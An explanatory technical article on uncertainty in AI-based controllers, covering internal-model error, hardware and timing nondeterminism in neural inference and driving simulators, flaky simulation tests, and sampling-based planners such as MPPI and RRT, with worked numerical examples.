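# Uncertainty inside AI-based controllers: nondeterminism, randomised control and imperfect internal models

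## What a controller computes and where its uncertainty arises

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a physical system and selects the next action on it. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are examples. In an AI-based controller, machine learning produces some or all of the program. A neural network (a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples) may detect obstacles in a camera image, predict what the traffic ahead will do, or turn the image directly into a steering angle. Such controllers drive cars, move robot arms, fly drones and regulate industrial plants.

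An AI-based controller may act differently on two occasions when it receives the same input, because of its hardware, its timing, or random numbers that its designers added on purpose. It may also act wrongly because it computes its actions from an inaccurate model of the world, and then it will usually make the same mistake every time. These two problems are easy to confuse, but a test that catches one can miss the other.

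### Once round the loop

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller recomputes its command many times a second. The true state of the car and its surroundings at time step t, x(t), includes position, speed, distance to the obstacle and anything else that affects what happens next. The controller cannot observe x(t) directly. Its radar and cameras provide an observation that omits part of the state and contains sensor noise. A state estimator uses this observation and earlier ones to compute a best guess, x̂(t). The classic estimator, the Kalman filter, weighs each new reading against a prediction according to how noisy the designer assumes each to be.

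The internal model, f̂, takes the estimate and a candidate action and predicts the state that would follow. The control algorithm uses such predictions to choose an action u(t), here a brake pressure. Its general form is π(· | x̂(t)), a probability distribution over actions given the estimated state, from which the controller draws u(t). An algorithm with no randomness is the special case in which one action has probability 1. The brakes then act on the real car, and the world moves on by its true dynamics:

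x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here w(t) stands for disturbances the controller cannot control, such as a gust or a patch of gravel. New sensor readings then arrive and the cycle repeats. The controller and car form a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Some neural controllers combine several of these steps in one network, and the internal model is then implicit in the network's settings, where nobody can read it directly.

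Uncertainty can enter at every step of a controller's operation. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of machines in which software and physical processes act on each other. It divides the path into perception, communication, computation, control and actuation, and describes errors at one stage passing on to later ones. One of its examples is a quadcopter that must hold a height of 10 metres. Its barometer reading fluctuates, a gust pushes it off its height, and the controller converts the height error into throttle through an estimated model of thrust. If the aircraft bobs around 10 metres, the cause may be poor filtering of the barometer reading or control settings that do not fit the physics of vertical flight, and the motion alone is not enough to identify which.

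So it pays to measure three quantities separately:

- **The spread of actions for one input.** Engineers can replay the same recorded observations to the controller a thousand times and see how much u varies.
- **The error of the internal model.** This is the gap between the prediction f̂(x, u) and the state that f(x, u, w) actually produces, and finding it means comparing predictions with outcomes.
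- **The spread of physical trajectories.** This appears only when the whole closed loop runs repeatedly, on a test track or in simulation.

Model error, randomness in the controller's actions and variation in the resulting trajectories are distinct, and none can be used as a measure of another. A controller with no random element can have a badly wrong model and still always choose the same action for the same input, while one with an excellent model may choose its actions at random. Gusts make trajectories differ even when the controller is deterministic, and feedback may then damp or amplify the differences.

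### A car that brakes too late

Suppose the car's internal model contains a tyre–road friction coefficient μ of 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, while the true value on this stretch of road is 0.5. Friction can slow the car by at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so from speed v the car needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop. At 20 m/s that is 29.1 m for μ = 0.7 and 40.8 m for μ = 0.5. The controller computes 29.1 m, adds a margin, and brakes 35 m before the obstacle. By its own reckoning it has 5.9 m to spare. The car in fact reaches the obstacle at √(v² − 2μg × 35), which comes to about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h.

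Soon after braking begins, the controller can use feedback to detect that the car is slowing at 4.9 m/s² instead of the predicted 6.9, and correct its estimate of μ. But the correction comes too late, because the brakes are already at their limit and the car needed to start braking earlier.

If the controller also has a timing fault, the computation takes 0.1 s longer on some runs, so the brake command goes out late and the car travels another 2 m at full speed.

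| True friction | Delay | Distance needed | Outcome when braking is due at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | 29.1 m | stops 5.9 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.7 | 0.1 s | 31.1 m | stops 3.9 m short |
| 0.5 | none | 40.8 m | hits at 7.5 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.1 s | 42.8 m | hits at 8.7 m/s |

The friction error repeats on every run. The car would collide in all of a hundred trials on this road and stop safely in all of a hundred on a dry road, so variation within either set would not reveal the error. The delay does cause visible variation, as cars that start identically stop up to 2 m apart, but it matters less here. The margin absorbs the delay when the friction value is right, and when the value is wrong the car crashes whether or not the delay occurs. A team that judged this controller by its repeatability would therefore fix the timing and leave the friction error that causes the crash.

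The example is simplified, but Khan and colleagues give friction as a typical parameter that engineers know only approximately. They mention that developers of autonomous vehicles may model roads with idealised friction values.

### Nondeterminism and randomness

"Nondeterministic" has a narrower meaning in computer science than in everyday speech. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) defines deterministic and nondeterministic systems without reference to probability. A system is deterministic if its current state and input determine its next state, and nondeterministic if the same state and input can lead to different next states.

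Engineers can describe the late brake command by a set or a distribution, depending on what they know about it. If they know only that the delay lies between 0 and 0.1 s, they have a set of possible stopping distances on the dry road, from 29.1 to 31.1 m, and any guarantee must hold for all of them. If they have logged thousands of runs and found the delay in one run out of fifty, they have a distribution and can calculate how often the car will stop beyond a given point. Randomised control, in which the program deliberately uses random numbers to choose actions, is also described by a distribution, which the designer specifies in advance. A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one, but it often reduces performance because the controller must prepare for combinations of events that hardly ever occur.

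### A drone with a known wind and an unknown mass

Uncertainty also differs in origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that remains even with a perfect model, such as wind gusts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce.

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, illustrate both with a drone. Weather data can supply a probability distribution for the wind. The mass lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, and nobody has any information about which values are likelier. The paper writes the drone's next state as a sum:

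next state = nominal prediction + epistemic error + random noise

The nominal prediction uses one guessed mass and ignores the wind. The epistemic error is the part of the prediction error that arises because the guessed mass differs from the true one. If the largest permitted input, 5, is a force in newtons and acts for a one-second step on a drone at rest in still air, the paper's equations give a speed of 6.7 m/s for the lightest drone and 4.0 m/s for the heaviest, while a guessed mass of 1 kg predicts 5.0 m/s. With no force and no motion the error is zero, so in this model readings from a drone that stays at rest can't be used to estimate its mass.

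Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, accept treating a drone's mass as random, like the wind, only where someone has grounds for saying how likely each mass is. If every mass in the range is simply assumed to be equally likely, a controller may perform well on average but fail with the heaviest drones, whose mass is the same on every flight. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* therefore requires a single controller that, for every mass in the range, succeeds with at least a stated probability over the wind.

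This treatment makes the model nondeterministic even though the mass of a real drone may never vary. Nondeterminism then describes the engineer's knowledge of the mass, and it has two possible readings. Either the mass is fixed at the start but unknown, or an imaginary adversary picks a new mass at every step. A guarantee against the adversary also covers the fixed mass, but it has to hold even for a drone whose mass changes during flight.

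The two kinds of uncertainty can also combine. Engineers estimate the distribution of the wind from a finite number of measurements, so they have epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric quantity. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, computed controllers for a simulated drone that had to reach a goal among obstacles in turbulence. For some controllers, they ignored the epistemic uncertainty and treated probabilities estimated from samples as exact. For others, they gave each probability a range, using a model called an interval Markov decision process. Over 10,000 simulated runs per setting, the controllers built on exact probabilities reached the goal much less often than calculated, while those built on ranges reached it at least as often as calculated. The simulated drone obeyed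 the same linear equations used to design the controllers, so the shortfall came from the estimated probabilities alone.

### Disputes over the division

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the result of a toss, the standard example of chance, better than by guessing. More generally, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a model that tracks more variables can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction is a modelling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world. Road friction is a good example. Across the millions of journeys a manufacturer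 must consider, friction varies from road to road with a measurable distribution, but for the car now approaching the obstacle it has a single value, which the controller has estimated incorrectly.

Another objection is to calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty survives any amount of the data a system meets in operation, yet disappears after a single observation of another kind. In the paper's construction, the outcome depends on a hidden fact with two equally likely values, about which the ordinary data carry no information. The uncertainty stays at log 2, or one bit, however long the system collects such data, until one observation through a different mechanism removes it. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because the outcome is certain once the fact is known. The braking car is a similar case. Gentle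 braking needs less grip than either μ = 0.5 or μ = 0.7 can supply, so in the simple friction model years of gentle driving would not distinguish the two values, but one hard stop would.

Machine-learning researchers also disagree on how to calculate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that the competing definitions of each term conflate several distinct mathematical quantities. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining candidate models disagree and another that measures it by how many remain. A few candidates that flatly contradict each other can therefore count as maximal uncertainty under the first measure and minimal uncertainty under the second.

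Much of this disagreement is about terminology, and a control engineer can work around it by stating which model is in use and which new measurement would reduce the uncertainty. It starts to matter when a safety decision depends on a number that a neural network outputs as "epistemic uncertainty", because that number may not measure what the engineer needs.

### Published taxonomies

Some authors add a class for models that lack a relevant variable. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, written at Bosch with automated driving in mind, call this ontological uncertainty. For example, a braking model with one friction value for the whole car cannot represent ice under the left wheels only. Longer lists of uncertainties go back well over a decade and can be used in hazard analyses such as STPA, which searches a control loop for unsafe commands. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty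 for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, by Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng, lists 26 sources, from missing requirements to sensor noise, for software that reconfigures itself while running. For *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues questioned researchers in that field, 54 in one round and 51 in another, and found that they disagreed about what uncertainty is. The vocabulary has not settled since. Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying Uncertainty Representation*, count nine definitions and five names for a single category, the place in a model where uncertainty appears. Khan and colleagues sort their 186 studies into 16 overlapping categories, with doubt about safety and specifications in 89 of them (47.8%) and uncertainty about the environment in 53 (28.5%). Those shares reflect what researchers publish, and 103 of the 186 studies come from two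 journals, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind causes an accident. One distinction that Mäkelburg and colleagues collect closely matches the braking car example. A static uncertainty is an unknown value that stays constant over time, like the friction of that stretch of road, while a dynamic one takes a new value at each use, like the delay.

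## Unintended variation from hardware, timing and software

The brake command in the friction example can be delayed even if the controller uses no random numbers. A program with fixed settings may compute a slightly different command from the same observations, or send the same command at a different moment. These differences come from the order in which a processor adds numbers, how it divides up neural-network arithmetic, the timing of competing programs and messages, and optimisers that run out of time.

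### Sums that depend on order

A computer stores most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Every addition rounds, so the grouping of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, which keeps about 16 digits:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The rounding difference is usually harmless, but it grows when the numbers differ greatly in size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which leaves 0 instead of 0.1. In the same study, summing the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

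Rounding alone doesn't make a program nondeterministic. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that a rounded result is wrong in the same way every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. A different processor or compiler setting can change that order, and so can running work in parallel. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks, splits long sums among many cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

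### Neural networks and batch size

Thinking Machines found that this race between cores, which engineers often blame, does not explain why a language model gives varying answers. Language-model software mostly avoids shared totals when it computes an output, and a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times returns the same bits each time.

Other people's requests change the order of addition. A server processes several requests in a batch, and its software splits up the sums according to the size of the batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores. The last digits of one user's result therefore depend on how busy the server is, which that user can neither see nor control.

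To measure the effect, the company sent the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It had switched off random sampling, so the model always chose its most probable next token (a word or part of one). The model still produced 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer, but from the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company substituted GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

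Other customers' traffic can therefore change the behaviour of a robot that asks a language model on a shared server what to do next. A robot that runs its network on board, one observation at a time, avoids varying batches but may still behave differently on another chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured both effects in models using 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. Depending on the configuration, 31–100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU, changing only the batch altered 6–25% of outputs. These figures count a whole text as different if one token changes, so they don't measure how often a robot would choose a different action.

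### Schedulers, messages and deadlines

Timing can change a command even when the arithmetic is identical. An operating system's scheduler controls when and on which core each program runs, and this depends on what else the computer is doing. Suppose a planner combines the latest camera image with the latest radar reading. If the camera program runs 50 ms late, the planner pairs a fresh radar reading with an old image, and a car at 20 m/s moves a metre in that time. Replaying the same sensor data may produce a different pairing.

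Deadlines cause a related problem in model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. An optimiser improves the plan in repeated passes, but the controller must send a command at the deadline even if the optimiser hasn't finished. Suppose the best deceleration is 6 m/s², and the optimiser starts from no braking and halves the remaining gap on each pass. It reaches 5.25 m/s² after three passes and 5.63 after four, so if a busy processor completes only three, the controller brakes less hard on the same input. After ten passes it reaches 5.99, and one pass more or less hardly matters. The danger is greater when there are two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because stopping early may change which one the controller follows.

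### How a rounding error becomes a different path

Whether a small difference survives depends on the closed loop. Let δ(t) be the gap between the states of two runs at step t. While the gap is small, a simple system obeys

δ(t+1) ≈ a · δ(t)

where a depends on both the controller and the physics. If a is 0.9, any gap shrinks to less than a hundredth of its size in 44 steps. If a is 1.1, a gap of 10⁻¹⁵ metres passes one centimetre after 315 steps, or about 16 seconds at 20 steps a second. Good feedback keeps a below 1. A lane-keeping controller steers back towards the same line whichever way the car has strayed, so most rounding differences die out.

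A decision threshold can abruptly turn a tiny difference between two runs into a large one. If a car brakes when its estimated probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.5, estimates of 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 lead to different commands. Feedback may not bring the runs back together. If the car goes left of an obstacle in one run and right in the other, the controller keeps it on the path it took in each run. Physical contact also creates thresholds, since a gripper either touches the rim of a bowl or misses it.

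Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced this process in simulated robot arms in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*. They kept the neural network, random seed, starting state and GPU model fixed and swapped an AMD processor for an Intel one. In one task from LIBERO, a widely used set of manipulation tests, the simulator's states on the two processors were already slightly different at the first step. The difference reached the rendered images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58 and the recorded outcome at step 88. Much of the growth came from contact forces on a bowl, including a mismatch in how it touched the table as the robot grasped and lifted it.

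The simulator's state diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks that Jiang and colleagues compared, but the difference affected the images and actions in only five. In CALVIN, another set of tests, changing the processor made no difference in any of 50 pairs of runs, while changing the GPU model altered the first action. Repeated runs on one machine matched bit for bit, so a laboratory with a single computer would have missed the variation. On a physical arm, sensor noise and wear would usually cause far larger differences than rounding does.

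Thresholds also exist inside neural networks. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a system that assigns images of a robot to discrete codes in an action vocabulary. Switching between two types of Nvidia GPU changed 2.5–8% of 10,240 assignments, probably because the affected images lay near a boundary between codes.

### Repeated runs in driving simulators

Many simulators run on video-game engines designed for speed, so they may not repeat a test exactly, even though this should be easier in simulation than anywhere else. Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on such an engine, by running six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times each. Vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed routes and no AI was driving, so any variation came from the simulator or the computer running it. The team also ran other software at the same time to load the processors by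 up to 95%. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats at each moment, and reported the largest value.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all conditions | Largest deviation before any collision, load at most 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
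| Vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | under 10⁻⁹ cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | under 10⁻⁹ cm | under 10⁻⁹ cm |

The team had set 1 cm as the largest acceptable deviation. CARLA stayed within it only when they limited the load and discarded everything after a collision. In the pedestrian accident, an uninvolved second car also began to deviate about five seconds later. Large deviations could also be rare. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm, so a random sample of 100 would have missed all three about 73% of the time.

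The variation can grow in more ways when a driving program is added. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) reran randomly generated tests in five setups built on the CARLA and BeamNG simulators. Depending on the setup and the safety requirement, 1% to 74% of the tests were "flaky", meaning that they sometimes passed and sometimes failed with nothing changed. In one test, the car narrowly missed a bicycle on one run and hit it on another. In another, it drove normally on one run, but on a later run it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

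The crash into the building may have been a simulation defect, since Amini and colleagues note that some reruns show events that are rare or impossible in the physical world. The bicycle collision, however, looks realistic. The setup that tested only lane-keeping had the fewest flaky tests, which fits the idea that feedback removes small differences when there are few discrete decisions.

Later work suggests that variation between runs depends heavily on the simulator. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions that simulated drone flights also differ between runs.

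### Making runs repeatable, and what it costs

Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the source of the variation, but it runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines ran 1,000 requests through a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55 and an improved one took 42. Using 32-bit numbers is a partial alternative that requires more memory and computing time. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, it cut the share of differing outputs to 0.51% or less, but it does not guarantee that all outputs will match.

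Fixing the order also ties a developer to particular hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that GPU generations round slightly differently, so repeatable results require a single type of chip. It also reports that the "deterministic" settings in common machine-learning software cover only some operations. A carmaker that changes its chip halfway through production can't assume that old test runs will repeat exactly on the new one.

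Timing is harder to control. Chance and colleagues recommend a fixed simulation time step and a mode in which the simulator waits for the controller, but their own runs still varied with both in place. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced but did not eliminate the variation under heavy load, and tying the simulator to one processor core helped by only about 2%. The debugging tool rr runs every process on a single core, which fixes the order of events but loses the speed of parallel execution.

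For a controller on a real vehicle, a designer can fix the number of optimiser passes. These passes must finish before the deadline even when the processor is busiest, so some computing capacity goes unused at other times. The designer can also hold back every command until the longest expected delay has passed. In the braking example, every dry-road stop would then take 31.1 m, the same distance as in the earlier runs with the longest delay.

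Recording variation is often easier than preventing it. *Retriever* (2026), a design for robot software, treats a controller that uses random numbers as a fixed function of its observations and a recorded stream of those numbers, so engineers can replay its decisions. If the robot calls a language model on somebody else's server, they must also save the model's answers, because sending the prompt again may produce different ones. A saved seed may not reproduce the same results on another device. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), a study of neural networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, reports that one measure changed by 2–4% between a CPU and a GPU, and so records the device alongside the seed. Replay is also limited in closed loop, because once engineers change the controller and it chooses a different action, the recorded observations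 no longer show what would have happened next.

If variation remains, testers can rerun each scenario, but that takes time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) lasted about 13 minutes on average, so repeating one 1,000 times would take one computer about nine days. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) of 82% to 96% in three setups. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree.

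Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, discarded 1–5% of its tests for this reason. This is reasonable when building a clean dataset but risky in a safety assessment, because a test whose result changes with the last digit of a sum may describe a car that only just avoids a collision, which the assessor needs to see.

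### Does determinism make a controller safe?

A deterministic controller can still be unsafe. The braking car with the wrong friction value, for example, crashes on every run. Repeatability does help engineers investigate, because they can reproduce the crash, find and correct the wrong value, and check that the same run now ends safely.

But repeatability can also give false confidence. Suppose testers made the bicycle scenario fully repeatable, and the version they happened to choose was one in which the car misses the bicycle. A hundred reruns would all pass because they would be the same run, but the car might still hit a bicycle that started a centimetre to one side. On a real road, the starting conditions never repeat exactly. So it makes sense to keep each run repeatable but change positions, delays and friction between runs, and to save every setting.

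Researchers disagree about how much repeatability to demand. Chance and colleagues treat it as a key requirement for a simulator because failures that don't recur are hard to debug, although they accept variation within a stated tolerance. Jiang and colleagues argue against requiring results to match bit for bit across different computers. They ask instead for full records of hardware, software and individual outcomes, and for success rates that agree within statistical error. The two positions suit different jobs. A developer needs an exact repeat of a run to find the cause of a crash, but estimating how often the car will crash requires many runs that differ in the ways real journeys do.

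## Planners that choose actions by random sampling

Many robot planners deliberately add randomness to the accidental variation caused by rounding and timing. They generate candidate plans at random, simulate each one with the internal model and use the results to build the next action. This works on problems where ordinary optimisers fail, because the planner only has to run the model forwards and add up a score for each plan. An optimiser that follows slopes has to calculate how a small change in the action alters the score, which is difficult when the score jumps, as it does when a gripper touches a bowl or a car clips a kerb.

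Random shooting, the simplest of these planners, samples many plans and keeps only the best-scoring one. Honda (2026) points out in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. Most current methods therefore combine information from many samples.

### One update of a plan

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is the most widely used of these methods. At every time step the controller goes through the same cycle:

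1. It takes its previous plan, for example the next 20 steering angles, and makes N copies, adding random numbers from a normal distribution to every angle.
2. It runs each copy through the internal model from the estimated present state, which gives N rollouts.
3. It adds up a cost S_i for each rollout, with charges for leaving the lane, hitting an obstacle, steering hard and so on.
4. It gives each copy a weight that falls as its cost rises: w_i = exp(−S_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(−S_j/λ).
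5. It averages the copies using these weights, carries out the first action of the averaged plan, and starts again from the next observation with the rest of the plan.

The designer chooses the temperature λ, which sets how sharply the weights favour low-cost plans. Suppose three copies have costs of 10, 12 and 20, and λ is 2. The exponentials are exp(−5) = 0.00674, exp(−6) = 0.00248 and exp(−10) = 0.00005. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If the three plans begin by steering 4° left, 1° left and 5° right, the car steers by their weighted average, 3.2° left.

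The most expensive plan had almost no influence, so this average rests on fewer than three samples. Schramm, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation*, measure this with the effective sample size, 1/Σw_i². It equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Here it is about 1.7. Changing only λ changes both the effective sample size and the action:

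| λ | Weights for costs 10, 12 and 20 | Effective sample size | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, under 0.00001 | 1.04 | 3.9° left |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 1.7 | 3.2° left |
| 20 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.7° left |

As λ approaches zero, the controller follows the best-scoring sample. As λ grows, the weights even out, the random changes cancel and the controller keeps to its old plan. According to Honda, a low λ can improve performance but may make the controller less robust to disturbances, while a high λ may make it too cautious. Many designers choose a fixed λ by hand.

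The cross-entropy method, which is closely related to MPPI, replaces the smooth weights with a cut-off. It keeps a fixed share of the lowest-cost plans, called the "elite", and gives them equal weight. If it kept the best two of the three plans above, it would steer 2.5° left whether the second plan's cost was 12 or 19. It then fits the centre and spread of a new sampling distribution to the elite, and repeats. Over several passes the samples gather around good plans, but they may settle too early around a mediocre one. Standard MPPI keeps its spread fixed and usually makes one pass per time step.

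### Why the same observation gives different actions

An MPPI controller given the same observation repeatedly, with fresh random numbers each time, produces different actions. How much they differ depends on N, λ and the sampling spread.

When N independent errors are added, they partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only as √N. Dividing the sum by N gives an average whose error shrinks as 1/√N. If the steering angles of the well-rated plans have a standard deviation of 2°, an average of 100 equally weighted samples varies by about 0.2° from replay to replay, and cutting this to 0.02° takes 10,000 samples. With unequal weights, the effective sample size is a better guide than N. With 1,000 rollouts but an effective sample size of 4, the planner's steering angle would vary by about 1°.

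Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes the planner's action repeatable but no more accurate, and engineers will not see the sampling error unless they also try other seeds.

Choosing the sampling spread is harder. A wide spread explores more possibilities but wastes most samples on poor plans, while a narrow one may miss the best plan. Honda says in one place that a narrower spread increases the number of samples needed, and in another cites proofs that it reduces the number. His plots suggest that both can be true, because a narrow spread works best when the previous plan is close to a good one and worst when it is far away. A narrow spread that works well on an open road may therefore fail when an obstacle suddenly appears and the car needs a very different plan.

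Averaging also causes trouble when there are two good plans. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally well by steering 4° left or 4° right. If half the good samples go each way, their average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. In practice the split is rarely even, and the side the car takes depends on the random samples. With 52 equally weighted samples on the left and 48 on the right, the car steers 0.16° left. The next round of samples starts from a plan that leans left, and the lean usually grows until the car is clearly passing on that side.

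Honda calls this a delayed decision because the planner commits to one side only when the obstacle is fairly near. He warns that the delay can be dangerous when the scene changes quickly. Some planners avoid the delay by clustering the samples and averaging only within the best cluster. Others use a different mathematical criterion that settles on one option, but this usually takes several passes and more computing time.

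### Rare hazards and narrow gaps

More samples make the average more precise, but a rare event can still escape all of them. Suppose a drone's internal model includes random gusts, and in one rollout in 1,000 a gust blows the drone into a wall. The chance that 1,000 independent rollouts all miss this is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 rollouts. The next update draws new samples and may reveal the hazard, but by then the drone is closer to the wall.

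Even a rollout that hits the wall may not help, because MPPI only gives that one plan a high cost and therefore a tiny weight in the average. The other 999 plans may be just as vulnerable to the gust, but they keep their weight because no gust struck in their rollouts. Honda's formulation defines a plan's cost as its expected cost over all the futures it could lead to. Estimating that requires several rollouts of every plan with different gusts, which leaves time for fewer plans.

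Narrow gaps pose a similar problem for rapidly exploring random trees (RRT), an older family of planners that search for a path instead of improving an existing plan. An RRT planner picks a random point, finds the nearest position already in its tree, and grows a short branch from there towards the point unless the branch would hit something. It stops when a branch reaches the goal. The basic algorithm is "probabilistically complete", which means that if a path with some clearance exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows without limit. It does not guarantee that the planner will find a path by a fixed deadline. If the only route runs through a narrow doorway, and each sample has a 1-in-1,000 chance of growing a branch through it, a planner that stops after 1,000 samples will fail to get through 37% of the time. The failure does not show whether the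 route is blocked or the planner ran out of time.

### What the theorems cover

Much of the theory of MPPI concerns an idealised "exact" algorithm that averages over the whole sampling distribution. A real controller averages over only N samples, which adds sampling error to any error the exact algorithm has.

Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, show that even exact MPPI misses the best plan. If cost rises more steeply on one side of the best steering angle than on the other, the weighted average lies towards the gentler side. They proved that if the standard deviation of the samples is multiplied by β and λ by β², then for small β the error in the actions shrinks at least as fast as β² and the resulting extra cost at least as fast as β⁴. Halving β should cut the error to about a quarter and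 the extra cost to about a sixteenth.

The proof assumes a smooth cost, no constraints and a single best plan. A fixed penalty for any collision makes the cost non-smooth, and an obstacle that the car can pass equally well on either side creates more than one best plan. Homburger and colleagues explicitly leave out the error from using a finite number of samples.

Whether repeated updates settle down is a separate matter, which Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, address for general nonlinear systems. They show that an exact MPPI update is one downhill step on a smoothed version of the cost:

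F = −λ log E[exp(−S/λ)]

where E is the average over the sampling distribution, with forbidden plans counting as zero. If the set of permitted plans has diameter D and the standard deviation of the samples is at least D/√12 in every direction, F never rises from one update to the next, and its slope at the current plan approaches zero. The plan may still end up in a local dip and not at the best solution.

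This condition is hard to meet in practice. For a plan of 20 steering angles, each limited to ±25°, the permitted set is a 20-dimensional box with a diameter of 50 × √20, or about 224°, so the condition requires a standard deviation of about 65° for every angle. If the samples centre on driving straight ahead, only about 30% of the values for each angle fall within the limits, and fewer than one plan in ten billion has all 20 angles within them. The exact algorithm can still average over the permitted plans, but a computer drawing 1,000 samples would almost never find one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and smaller spreads also work in the linear example that Fazlyab and colleagues analyse.

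The two results give different advice about the spread because they measure different things. Homburger and colleagues recommend shrinking it, which brings the exact solution closer to the true optimum, while Fazlyab and colleagues require a wide spread, which guarantees steady progress on the smoothed cost.

For a finite number of samples, Fazlyab and colleagues show only that the expected progress holds up to two error terms, caused by random variation and bias in the weighted average. They leave a full analysis of the size of these terms and of MPPI's closed-loop behaviour to future work. Honda reports earlier probabilistic bounds on sampling error but says the combined effect of sample count, λ, spread and the shape of the cost is not yet fully understood. Engineers often have to find a large enough N by trial and error.

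Fazlyab and colleagues compared one update per observation with ten in a simulated car-steering task, using 1,024 samples per update. Ten updates reduced the average cost from 26.1 to 23.9 but increased the running time from 16.8 to 47.8 seconds. They averaged over only three random seeds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Getting more from each sample

Because error falls so slowly with N, researchers try to reduce the variance of the samples instead. One way is to describe each plan with fewer numbers. A robot arm with seven joints and 20 time steps needs 140 numbers, but a smooth curve through five points per joint needs only 35. The planner then cannot represent jerky plans, even if one of them is the best. Another way is to replace random points with a Halton sequence, whose points are spread more evenly. Fazlyab and colleagues used antithetic samples in one experiment,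 pairing each random change with its mirror image so that part of the error cancels.

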